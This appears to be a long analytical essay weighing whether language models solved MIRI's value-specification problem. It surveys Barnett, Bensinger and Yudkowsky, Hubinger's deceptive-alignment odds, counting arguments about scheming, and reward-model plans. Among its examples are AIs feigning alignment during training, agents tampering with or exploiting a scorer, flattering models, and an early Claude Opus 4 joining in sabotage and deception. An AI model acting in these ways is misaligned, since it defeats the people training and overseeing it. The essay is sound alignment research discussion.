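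In a passage Barnett quotes, the 2017 agenda says that a system needs more than the intelligence to figure out the intended goals, because its builders must also make it pursue them. It then says that writing out people's full intentions is implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. The passage therefore describes both making a system care about the goals and specifying them as difficulties. Bensinger has pointed out that the 2014 agenda also explains that the problem isn't machines being bad at language. That rules out one misreading of MIRI, but Barnett doesn't defend that reading.

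Another MIRI agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, divided its research problems into "value specification" and "error tolerance", with some overlap. Error tolerance means limiting the damage when programmers make mistakes. Neither heading refers to getting a system to care about a goal. Soares made a similar division in his 2017 talk about the cauldron, where he said the serious question was how to ensure that the specified objectives were correct and how to minimize accidents when they weren't. These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI had only ever thought it difficult to get a system to care about a goal.

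### The Arbital pages

Barnett took his definition of value identification from Arbital's *Value identification problem*, which Yudkowsky last edited in December 2015. The page's sub-problems help answer Bensinger's question about whether the page refers to an AI's beliefs or its goals. In one, someone asks an AI to make people happy, and it fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. In another, programmers who want an AI to cure cancer show it healthy patients, but it sees only pixels from a webcam, so the programmers have to get from those pixels to a goal about the patients themselves.

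These examples are about goals, so a system that only had accurate beliefs about what people value would not have solved the problem. But they are about *which* goal the AI has. The AI that fills the universe with tiny happy objects is competently pursuing a goal, but the programmers failed to pick the right one. Barnett was therefore right to treat this as separate from getting an AI to pursue a goal at all, though a function that people can query meets only part of the page's requirements.

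He found stronger support on Arbital's page about fully updated deference, which he assumed Yudkowsky wrote. It describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and outputs what people truly value, called V. A superintelligence would be good at working out the physical facts, so such a function would "probably" solve "the whole problem". The programmers wouldn't need to write V by hand, because they could look for a shorter rule, ΔU, that arrives at V after taking account of the evidence:

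ΔU, given all available evidence, outputs V

According to the page, nobody had made a formal proposal for ΔU by 2017 that others hadn't immediately shot down.

Barnett put this passage to Bensinger, who had written that MIRI never considered an explicit value function an important part of alignment. The passage makes Bensinger's statement hard to defend, even if "the whole problem" means only value identification and not alignment in general. But GPT-4 judges outcomes that somebody has already put into words or pictures. It couldn't do anything useful with a list of every particle in the universe, so it is not the function the passage describes.

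One might object that MIRI had always wanted a much higher standard than ordinary judgement. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had recommended building AIs for limited tasks before attempting an unrestricted one, and as late as 2015 had still thought it would be hard to identify which outcomes were acceptable for such tasks. A task AI can do without an ideal theory of value, but it has to recognize unacceptable side effects, notice ambiguities and ask about them. GPT-4 could do a fair amount of this. Barnett's reply is a good one, but the task AIs Yudkowsky had in mind would be powerful enough to cure cancer. They would consider far stranger plans than GPT-4 did, and their judgement would have to remain reliable about all of them.

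### What MIRI expected before superintelligence

The best argument that MIRI should have changed its mind is about when AIs would come to understand people. One commenter under Barnett's post pointed out that everyone agreed a superintelligence would, so the dispute was about what would happen before then. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had clearly expected AIs to understand human concepts only after becoming superintelligent, or very slightly before. Barnett guessed in a footnote that this expectation was partly why specifying values had looked so difficult.

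Part of the evidence is a LessWrong exchange from 2010. Someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said," adding that he would try to remember the line. The commenter had been arguing that progress would be fast, as it had been in chess, where computers went from playing legal games to beating grandmasters in a few decades. Another reader therefore objected that the exchange had nothing to do with alignment specifically. Barnett said he had claimed only that it provided some support. The exchange suggests that Yudkowsky expected little time between fluent language and superintelligence, but it doesn't suggest that he would have known how to use more time.

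Bensinger accepted that the early arrival of GPT-level language, which neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted, should change some of their views about AI. He did not accept that it would have made them hopeful. He was fairly sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that machines would be good at language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have said that this solved a major part of the problem. Bensinger also argued that the Outcome Pump's inability to understand English wasn't essential to the story, because a Pump that was good at conversation would still need the right content in its goals.

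Bensinger said that if MIRI had thought alignment looked hard largely because machines were bad at language, it should be easy to find someone there saying so in the previous 20 years. His own 2013 essay comes fairly close to saying this. He gave the difficulty of language as one reason not to rely on an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, and said that an early AI might not be able to understand them. He didn't call this the main obstacle, and some of his other objections would apply however good machines became at language. But a reader in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that a weak AI with a good grasp of English would remove one of the obstacles.

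Early language ability also weakens the argument about the seed. Bensinger was right that programmers can't consult a superintelligence before they build it, but they can consult a weaker model. A developer can ask today's model to score the next one's answers or look for mistakes in its instructions. A commenter under the wishes essay thought a key question was whether an AI's understanding of human values would be available while people could still control it. Bensinger worried in his 2013 essay that people would learn to build a decent artificial programmer before an excellent artificial ethicist. GPT-4 was not an excellent ethicist, but it could discuss ethics sensibly while still far from being able to improve itself without people.

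When Bensinger asked how good language skills would help, one critic suggested making AI systems reason in text that people could read, and told him to spend five timed minutes thinking of more ideas. Developers have since built many models that write out their reasoning, and people check it for signs of trouble. This is a real use for early language ability, but it only helps while the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

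Another commenter defended MIRI by saying that its researchers had always expected the hard problems to appear in systems at or above human level. On this view, GPT-4 was a surprising kind of system but provided little evidence about those problems. A comment under the 2013 essay supports this. Its writer warned that many flawed designs would seem to work while an AI was less capable than people. For example, an AI that wants its operators to press a reward button might behave well while it can't outwit them, and take control of the button later. Long before GPT-4 existed, then, at least some people in these discussions had a reason not to be reassured by good behaviour in weak systems. But this doesn't rule out using weak systems to help align stronger ones.

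### The 2024 disclaimer

In the disclaimer he added to the wishes essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky pointed out that its central example, the Outcome Pump, was not an AI. He argued that he would have used an AI as the example if he had been writing about what AIs couldn't do. The Pump's failure is therefore not evidence either way about whether a superintelligence could understand people.

Still, the essay does seem to bear on AI. Yudkowsky began it by distinguishing three kinds of genies: those that are safe to ask for help, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He later considered what more intelligent genies might do, and Bensinger's follow-up applied the lesson to superintelligence. According to the disclaimer itself, the essay's point about complexity is part of a larger argument about what a superintelligence would have to want.

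Barnett replied in the comments that he couldn't tell whether the disclaimer was aimed at him, and that he was criticizing the larger argument. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect device for evaluating outcomes would not change how much had to go inside the AI, which was the essay's narrow point. Another reader defended Barnett, saying that he had not disputed the narrow point and that the disclaimer had raised the larger argument first.

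Another commenter rejected the disclaimer's distinction between complexity and prediction. They argued that something is harder to learn to predict the longer its shortest description is, so Yudkowsky couldn't claim to be writing about only one of them. The two are closely related, but they can matter to different degrees. A superintelligence might have more than enough evidence to learn even a very complicated set of values, while its builders still had no reliable way to make those values its goal.

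Another commenter tried to work out how complexity could make caring difficult even if the AI understood everything. Suppose an AI gets its goal from a process that nobody knows how to steer, and that process favours simple goals. An AI would then be unlikely to end up with human values, because they are complex. A critic replied that it would be unlikely to end up with *any* particular goal. If a goal takes N bits to specify, then roughly:

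chance of getting it by luck = 1 / 2^N

With only 20 bits, the chance is about one in a million. Complexity matters much more if builders have partial control, enough to give an AI a simple goal but not a complicated one. Yudkowsky's account of his argument is therefore coherent, but it depends on an assumption about control that the wishes essay doesn't discuss.

One reviewer of Barnett's post found the disclaimer implausible and still read the essay as a parable about AI. According to the reviewer, people on LessWrong in 2007 thought that only a superintelligence could extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone before they could use those values. In the reviewer's view, language models had since shown otherwise, and people had changed their minds without noticing. The reviewer also argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's old essays in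 2024 could remember them better than someone who read them in 2008. That is a fair reason not to treat an author's memory as decisive, although Yudkowsky still has better evidence than anyone else about what he meant.

A more sympathetic commenter remembered that when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, people really were proposing to solve alignment with their favourite system of ethics or a program that tracked smiling faces. An essay about why short specifications fail was a sensible answer to those proposals. The same commenter admitted taking a while to understand what Yudkowsky was trying to say.

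### What the texts support

None of these texts predicts that a superintelligence would misunderstand people, and several say it would understand them but that this wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky is right that the wishes essay is not evidence that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

MIRI's researchers did treat specifying values as a hard and important problem. The best evidence is in the 2015 paper and the research agendas, which are much more explicit about this than the wishes essay that people usually argue about. So the claim that the only hard part was ever supposed to be making an AI care about human values is false, at least as a description of what MIRI published between about 2013 and 2017.

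Barnett is less convincing about how much of that problem GPT-4 solved. In these texts, MIRI mostly asks for a specification that would stay correct after the AI had revised its picture of the world and searched for the highest-scoring outcome it could find. GPT-4 showed that ordinary judgements about ordinary outcomes were easier to get than many of the examples suggested, but those judgements are probably the easier part of what MIRI wanted.

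MIRI's researchers were wrong about timing, and Bensinger has said so. They seem to have expected AI to gain little useful understanding of people before superintelligence, so they had little reason to write about how they would use that understanding. Bensinger believes Yudkowsky would not have been reassured in 2008, which is plausible, but he said this in 2023 and no earlier text confirms it. The old writings also can't show whether Yudkowsky *should* have been reassured, because that depends on whether a model that can describe human values makes it any easier to build one that cares about them.

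## Why might caring be harder to instil than knowing?

Developers improve what a network knows and shape what it does in the same way, by making many small adjustments to its weights. So it isn't obvious why one should be much harder than the other. In the comments under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky mostly stated that caring was much harder to instil. Bensinger gave a reason, and others have since added more.

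### What corrects a mistake

Bensinger claimed that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has unwanted preferences. An AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably reason badly about economics and about people too, because all three depend on drawing good inferences from evidence. Its errors hurt its performance in many areas at once, and fixing one tends to help with the others. But an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics as one that cares a great deal. Knowledge of human values therefore comes with general competence, while builders have to instil concern for those values deliberately.

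He illustrated the difference with the world economy. To give an AI an accurate picture of it, people would teach the AI sound habits of reasoning and enough basic knowledge to work out the rest, rather than have it memorize a long list of facts. This shortcut wouldn't make the AI *value* some complicated state of the economy, since better reasoning would only help it bring about whatever it already valued. Bensinger thinks complexity of value multiplies the difficulty of instilling preferences, though it wouldn't be the main obstacle by itself.

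A commenter objected that developers choose which mistakes a model is penalized for. If half of the training examples and half of the tests reward the model for doing the right thing, it is penalized as much for bad conduct as for bad predictions. Developers should then expect good conduct for the same reason they expect good predictions.

Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose builders want it to play Atari games well and, as in Yudkowsky's puzzle, to want as much diamond as possible. In the example, training instead leaves it wanting to calculate digits of pi. It notices that its builders want diamonds and concludes that making diamonds is the best way to be able to calculate pi. If it makes 500 diamonds in training, it earns the same reward as an AI that really wants diamonds and also makes 500, so the reward does not steer training from the first AI towards the second.

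He also argued that goals don't support one another the way skills do. Whatever makes the AI better at one Atari game will tend to make it better at others, but won't make it care more about diamonds. If training gets the AI halfway, to valuing carbon atoms, that adds no pressure to value the way diamond arranges them, whereas an AI with half the skills it needs has a use for the rest.

The commenter disputed this last point, arguing that a model that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that lying to Nazis is fine, will lose points whenever the exception comes up. The feedback becomes finer as the model's mistakes do, just as a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk cleanly. In the commenter's view, developers control every adjustment, so there is no general law about which lessons lead a model to learn others.

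The commenter seems to be right about conduct. Training can fill in the rest of a partly learned value system, but it relies on the people who score the answers, so it is only as good as their judgement and only covers cases they think of. If they reward flattery, the model learns to flatter. By contrast, a false belief about how much weight a bridge can hold will eventually cause trouble even if every rater shares it. Bensinger also pointed out that raters couldn't penalise an AI for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

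None of this helps with the AI that wants digits of pi, which already behaves perfectly. But to pretend, that AI has to understand what its programmers want, have plans that extend beyond training, and work out that playing along will further those plans. A network still learning to move a paddle across a screen can't do any of this. If it has already developed an interest in diamonds by the time it can, it may have no rival goal left to hide. Turner wanted to reward his diamond-making AI early for much the same reason. Whether the interest in diamonds or the ability to pretend develops first is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between training methods.

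Another participant thought that agents do face consequences for bad goals. An animal that feels no pain burns itself badly on a hot stove, and other agents may destroy or modify an AI whose goals threaten them. This pressure is real, but it mainly trains an AI not to alarm anyone who could shut it down, and it would disappear once nobody could do so.

### When every goal gets cheaper

Barnett argued that language models had made human values much easier to point to. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed in a comment on Barnett's post but said this didn't help, because a better world model makes everything easier to point to, including goals nobody wants an AI to have. He thought the important quantity was how complicated the wanted goal is compared with competing goals, given what the AI already knows.

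This argument assumes that training tends to find the simplest system that fits the data. One way to express that is to say that each extra bit needed to pick out a goal halves its chance:

odds of the rival against the wanted goal = 2^(bits for the wanted goal − bits for the rival)

Some invented numbers show what happens as the world model improves.

| World model | Wanted goal | Rival goal | Odds in favour of the rival |
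|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40 bits | 25 bits | 2^15, or 32,768 to 1 |
| Better, with 10 bits off each goal | 30 bits | 15 bits | 2^15, or 32,768 to 1 |
| Better, with 20 bits off the wanted goal and 5 off the rival | 20 bits | 20 bits | 1 to 1 |

In the second row, the intended goal has become about a thousand times more likely to be hit by chance, but so has the rival goal, so the odds between them are unchanged.

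These are the odds before training has tested either goal. Training examples change them:

odds after training = odds before training × (chance that the rival fits the examples ÷ chance that the wanted goal does)

Suppose 25 of the examples distinguish between the goals, because an AI with the wanted goal would get them all right and an AI with the rival goal would get each one right only half the time. The odds become 2^15 ÷ 2^25, or 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wanted goal. A fairly small amount of good evidence can therefore overcome a large head start. But if the AI with the rival goal knows what the trainers want and provides it, the examples fit both goals equally well, and the odds stay at 32,768 to 1 in favour of the rival goal however many examples there are.

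Hubinger worried most about this last case, called deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Nearly any long-term goal would give it a reason to do this, so the chances of all such goals add up. Each might be as complicated as the wanted goal, at 40 bits, but if there were 32,768 of them, the odds against the wanted goal would again be 32,768 to 1. He saw some hope in language models, because the goal of simply predicting well might be quite easy to point to, perhaps easier than the deceptive goals, though he thought it could go either way.

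The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows the real numbers, and it isn't clear how to measure them. Elsewhere, Hubinger has treated simplicity as roughly the length of the program someone would write to reproduce what the network does. That length depends on the programming language. Changing languages makes little proportional difference to a very long program, but it could easily reverse a gap of 15 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary text. The practical question is which goals gradient descent finds easily, and researchers have to train networks to find out.

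The assumption that a better world model reduces the bits needed to specify every goal by the same number is also empirical. Language models learn from text in which people constantly discuss kindness, honesty and what they owe each other. This might save more bits for the wanted goal than for most of its rivals, as in the table's last row. Hubinger said only that the relative difficulty doesn't *necessarily* change. GPT-4's good answers are evidence that human values now take few bits to specify, but not evidence of how the gap between the wanted goal and its rivals has changed.

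### Counting possible goals

The example with 32,768 rivals depends on how many rivals there are. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, had discussed arguments of this kind in a report on scheming, which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal. There are therefore in some sense more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

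Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They took the case of a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. The network trained on 992 questions, which leaves this many ways of answering the rest:

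19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

That number has about 430 million digits, and only one of these ways is addition. The share of ways that get even half of the unseen questions right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. If every way were equally likely, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition, but real networks do learn it.

Bad networks exist, but training somehow avoids them. Belrose and Pope describe work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would get 50%. Some of these were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

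Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, makes the same objection with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if they pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" is therefore ambiguous unless they specify how they draw the line. In the same way, a count of possible goals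 means little without an account of how training picks one.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended a corrected version in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that counting networks amounts to measuring simplicity, because more networks follow a simpler rule. For example, if a tiny network's weights take up 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible networks. A rule that needs only 4 of those bits leaves 6 free, so 2^6 = 64 networks follow it, while only one network follows a rule that needs all 10. Counting networks instead of behaviours therefore favours simple rules, such as addition, and no longer implies that networks can't generalize.

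Byrnes then applied the corrected count to goals. If an AI is capable of scheming, every goal is compatible with high scores in training, and there are far more possible goals than helpful ones. He acknowledged that deceiving people takes extra computation, because the deceiver has to track both the truth and the false story, but thought this might matter very little in a powerful AI. He also agreed that the count is negligible evidence for doom if, for other reasons, scheming isn't a realistic possibility. Without a separate argument that training produces the foresight and long-term planning that scheming requires, then, the count can't show that an AI will become a schemer.

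Zack Davis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, lowered his very high rating of the essay after reading Byrnes. But he still rejected the simpler argument that developers won't get what they train for because many different systems could do well in training. He cited an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right and ignore it. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training levels, the program learned to go for the coin. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the intended one was simpler.

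A critic replied that the unwanted ways of generalizing still vastly outweigh the wanted ones, however anyone weighs them. Davis asked why that wouldn't also rule out things deep learning already does. For example, chatbots follow instructions in other languages even when they learned to follow instructions from English examples. His reply rebuts a general claim that training never does what developers want, but it doesn't address Byrnes's point that the program in the coin game was much too simple to scheme.

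The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar objection in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun miss the target, he wrote, but we can't infer from this how likely they are to hit it when they aim. A MIRI researcher agreed that the size of the space of values is a poor argument by itself, and said it must be combined with the claim that developers exert only weak pressure towards good goals. That claim is about training methods, so evidence about them could confirm or refute it.

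In a similar exchange in the replies to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a commenter argued that among all possible settings of an enormous network's weights, some would be superintelligent, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The post's author replied that most strings of DNA that could produce something as clever as a mouse would produce it without legs, yet evolution regularly produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that produces concern for people as regularly. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepted that counting should give *some* evidence.

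The commenter also gave some rough figures, described as the first numbers that came to mind. A random superintelligent network would have practically no chance of being friendly. Learning from human data might raise this to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. If these figures are even roughly right, the original count is of little use, because the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on the details of training.

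### Does an AI have a goal to get wrong?

Belrose and Pope's more basic objection is that counting goals assumes an AI stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. They think "goal" is just a convenient description of how a system behaves. In their example, a hospital's software uses a language model to generate many possible surgical plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Someone could say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it considered far more plans, it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers. It would probably pick a plan whose risk it had underestimated, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

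The example shows that a strong search for a high score need not produce a cunning plan. It is less convincing for agents that developers reward for completing long real-world tasks, since training would favor plans that work over useless ones. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is far more confident than their arguments justify, because refuting a bad reason to expect scheming doesn't show that it almost certainly won't happen.

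### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares restated MIRI's case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, they use the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red to explain why an AI might not want what its training rewarded. The AI might like red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or the owner's approving looks. Most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences. They all lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different things once the AI is much smarter and has more options.

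Another part of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains why training might produce the wrong preferences even without scheming. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct because evolution could produce that instinct far more easily than an understanding of winter and the ability to plan for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to find whatever mechanism improves behaviour soonest. They add that the training data often don't distinguish between helping people and getting them to *say* they were helped. A model that learned to do the latter would flatter its users, as several models have.

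This is a better argument than the claim that many motives could lead to painting a barn, because it gives a reason to expect a particular wrong motive. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, "what people rate highly" may be simpler than "what is good for people", and it fits the data better wherever the raters were wrong. Developers can test for this motive by finding cases where the two differ, and can add those cases to the training data, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Such cases are hard to find when the raters can't tell which answer is better.

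The book also relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could in principle have almost any goal. In the supplement's *Orthogonality*, an AI that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes could get top marks in an ethics exam and be unmoved by its own answers. This is a good reply to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be kind, but it shows only that knowing without caring is possible. The supplement says that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal.

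*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* takes up Bensinger's point about half a value system. A superintelligence that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever. One that cared slightly about people getting what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish to destroy humanity, or might count nematodes as people and build them a paradise. Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, to argue that caring about people in the right way is a small target, and that an AI could miss it while having many humanlike drives.

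In a footnote on the same page that bears directly on Barnett's argument, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI wouldn't need a complete list of human preferences if its builders could get it to aim at whatever people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. Loading in all of human value can therefore be no harder than instilling that one indirect goal. They still consider this out of reach with present methods, and they think it matters much more that an AI should let people correct it. But the number of human preferences matters much less here than it did in the 2007 essay. The remaining difficulty is getting an AI to adopt any intended goal precisely and keep it.

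### What good behaviour can tell us

Davis wrote a dialogue between the two sides after GPT-4 came out. The pessimist says, as Bensinger had ten years earlier, that the genie knows but doesn't care. The optimist answers that getting machines to do what people want can't be neatly separated from making them more capable, and gives an example of GPT-4 accepting correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of evidence in the supplement's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually coincide with helping would both be pleasant most of the time. They see no reason to assume that a model trained to act friendly has become kind, just as a model that plays a sea captain hasn't become one. They therefore look at unusual cases, such as an early version of Claude Opus 4 that readily took part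 in sabotage and deception when its instructions invited that sort of reasoning. This case also counts somewhat against Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate for spontaneous scheming, although scheming when invited isn't quite spontaneous.

Ordinary good behaviour is still some evidence, though it is weak if both theories predict it. People who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023 should become a little less worried each time a new model doesn't. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to the book, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The complaint is reasonable when applied to "weird drives", which could explain almost any behaviour, but less fair to the claim about ratings and real helpfulness, which makes predictions.

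The same reply objects to the book's reliance on an analogy with evolution, which Soares had already used in his cauldron talk. To see how much people care about passing on their genes, Yudkowsky and Soares ran an informal poll asking whether respondents would pay a dollar for a million babies to be born with one of their chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Nearly half said no. The objection is that evolution had no way to show early humans the idea of genetic fitness, let alone correct their attitude to it, while a language model learns from an enormous amount of text what its developers want. Pope has made this argument at length.

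Selective breeding may be a closer comparison, since breeders have a trait in mind. Critics of the book have asked why developers couldn't produce friendly AI much as people produced friendly dogs. A MIRI staff member answered that breeders start with an animal whose basic nature is already set and can change it only so much. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but Davis thought developers had an advantage over breeders because they can specify billions of examples of what they want.

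Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, separates two worries that the book tends to conflate. The first is that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI's motives will apply in a new situation, and so harder to ensure safety. The second is the book's central argument, that motives that aren't exactly right lead to catastrophe once the AI is powerful enough. An AI could have strange motives and still behave safely in every situation it actually meets.

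### How predictable is training?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Davis thinks the evidence points the other way. Researchers have found that separate training runs often reach solutions connected by a continuous path of equally good ones, and that models with different training data can develop internal representations similar enough to swap. If training is this regular, developers could use ordinary experiments to learn how data lead to goals before anything dangerous exists.

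A MIRI employee replied that regularity wouldn't be enough. Networks may reliably find the simplest rule that fits the data, but people don't know what that rule is. For example, image classifiers can rely on patterns that predict the right label but that no human would notice, so they make mistakes no human would make. Training could likewise produce the same wrong goal every time. Davis accepted that nobody knows which data would instil the whole of human values, but he objected that this is a different problem from having countless possible outcomes and calls for different research.

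In an essay in early 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticized another assumption, that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. One defender of Amodei's view described a programming agent that understands that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software. It simply writes the code, because training has shaped it to do that and given it no interest in power. If an AI can know what people value without caring, as Bensinger's genie does, it can also know that power would be useful without caring about that. A critic answered that even if some AIs are like this, somebody else could build a stronger one that does pursue power. That may be true, but it concerns competition between developers and isn't evidence that the first AI would be unsafe.

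How far this applies to future AI depends partly on how people build it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) expects future AI to be quite different from today's language models, and to pursue its goals with complete indifference to people unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. His pessimism is therefore compatible with language models being fairly easy to align. Davis thinks present models are fairly safe, much as internet text is, because they mostly produce more text like it. He expects the danger to grow as AI systems gain more of their abilities from reinforcement learning, and from data that other AIs produce too quickly for people to check. A mistake in the rewards would then matter much more, even though training would be correctly optimising for those rewards.

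## Could a model's judgement serve as another system's goal?

In an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who has worked at OpenAI, Barnett suggested using a good value function as a reward model. Kokotajlo kept asking what developers would then do with it.

### Barnett's plan

Kokotajlo first wondered whether Barnett wanted to ask GPT how good each outcome was and have a maximizer treat the answers as its utility function. He doubted that Barnett meant this. After Barnett brought up reward models, Kokotajlo restated the plan as a way of training a second system:

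1. Developers describe an outcome to a capable language model and ask whether it is good.
2. They use the answers as rewards to train an agent, which might itself start as a copy of the same model. The agent attempts all sorts of tasks, and the scorer grades the immediate results.
3. They rely on a separate solution to inner alignment, so that the agent adopts the goal they meant the rewards to teach.
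4. They fix whatever bugs remain.

Barnett said this was basically his proposal, but that a real version would need a lot of engineering that nobody could write down in advance. He hoped someone would find a better plan, and he put the chance that the general strategy would work to his own satisfaction at more than 50%.

He was thinking of systems about as capable as people. He said supervising a superintelligence would still be a problem, though millions of aligned human-level systems would probably help a lot. He also left open how to rule out catastrophic bugs and what to do about values that drift as culture changes.

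His odds seem to apply to a plan that already includes a solution to inner alignment. Kokotajlo objected that this was a lot to assume. If solving inner alignment means that developers can give an AI the objectives they want, and that the AI keeps those objectives in situations very unlike its training, then it sounded to him like basically the whole alignment problem.

### Goals that fit the same rewards

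Kokotajlo also asked which goal Barnett wanted the agent to end up with. He listed three goals that would all earn high rewards in ordinary training but lead to different behaviour later.

| The agent aims at outcomes that... | If it could tamper with the scorer | If it finds a harmful text that the scorer rates highly |
|---|---|---|
| the scorer rates as good | It tampers | It produces the text |
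| the scorer would rate as good if it were working normally | It has no reason to tamper | It produces the text |
| are good for people | It has no reason to tamper | It does not produce the text |

Barnett chose the goal in the middle row. To show how that could go wrong, Kokotajlo imagined the agent reading a research paper that contains a text of this kind. The text is harmful or dishonest, but the scorer would give it a top score under normal conditions, without any tampering. Once the agent knows about the text, it has a reason to produce it, even if its training ended long ago and it no longer receives rewards. Kokotajlo thought it was plausible that such a goal would still be safe enough, but he was sceptical and wanted to see the argument.

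In this example, training has given the agent exactly the goal Barnett asked for, so the fault is entirely in the scorer. Developers might reduce this fault by asking the scorer a different question. If it were given a description of the whole episode, including that the agent was exploiting a known flaw, it would probably rate the outcome as bad. But the description would have to be honest and complete, and the agent may be the only one able to write it.

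Another commenter expected the plan to fail because unusual inputs can fool trained language models and will continue to, much as drugs and brainwashing can fool people. This commenter suspected that Barnett's main intuition was about a single language model that uses tools and acts on common-sense morality, with no separate scorer. That design would avoid the problem of connecting two systems, but it depends on how models behave rather than how well they judge.

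### Phoning a friend

Bensinger objected that an instruction to phone a stranger would be as short as one to consult GPT-4, and asked what GPT-4 adds that a telephone doesn't. He said that phoning a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, wouldn't help much either.

One commenter replied that the person on the phone is at a great disadvantage because they don't know the situation, couldn't take in all the details even if someone explained them, and think more slowly than the system asking. A language model built into that system could use the same world model and follow its reasoning directly. The commenter added that developers who build with such a model have the right concepts to point at from the start, unlike the programmers of a seed AI, but admitted that pointing at them is hard with current tools.

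A model could also grade much faster than a person. Suppose training involves 10 million attempts at tasks and a person needs one minute to grade each. At 2,000 working hours a year, grading them all would take one person about 83 years. Bensinger himself had mentioned large numbers of new moral judgements as a possible benefit of models.

The comparison with a telephone understates what a model could do in training, but it is fair about the quality of the answers, which sharing a world model doesn't necessarily improve. If the scorer and the agent start as copies of the same network, they probably share many mistakes. Because judgements are easy to produce, the agent also gets 10 million chances to come across a bad one. The plan also doesn't specify whose judgement the model should report. Another commenter suggested that the program might end up asking GPT what Sam Altman, the head of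 OpenAI, thinks is good.

### The most facelike face

Soares's doubts about connecting GPT-4's answers to a powerful optimizer resemble an earlier disagreement about pictures of faces between him and Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts.

Grace had pointed out that networks learn to make convincing human faces from examples, without anyone listing everything a face needs, and that they don't leave out anything important. If human values are similar, a network could learn them without losing an essential part, contrary to what Yudkowsky's early essays might lead people to expect. Soares answered that the relevant test is to ask for the most facelike thing possible, which need not look like a face at all.

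One commenter called this confused and tried a version of the test. The image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The commenter set all the numbers to zero, which gives a highly typical picture, and got a normal face.

Another commenter replied that this finds a *typical* face, while an AI that chooses between futures will look for the *highest-scoring* one. Someone who wants a really good essay has no use for the most probable essay, which might be one word repeated until the model runs out of space. They need a measure of essay quality that stays reliable when a powerful search is looking for essays that score well. Early programs that altered pictures to raise a classifier's score produced strange, dreamlike images instead of better pictures.

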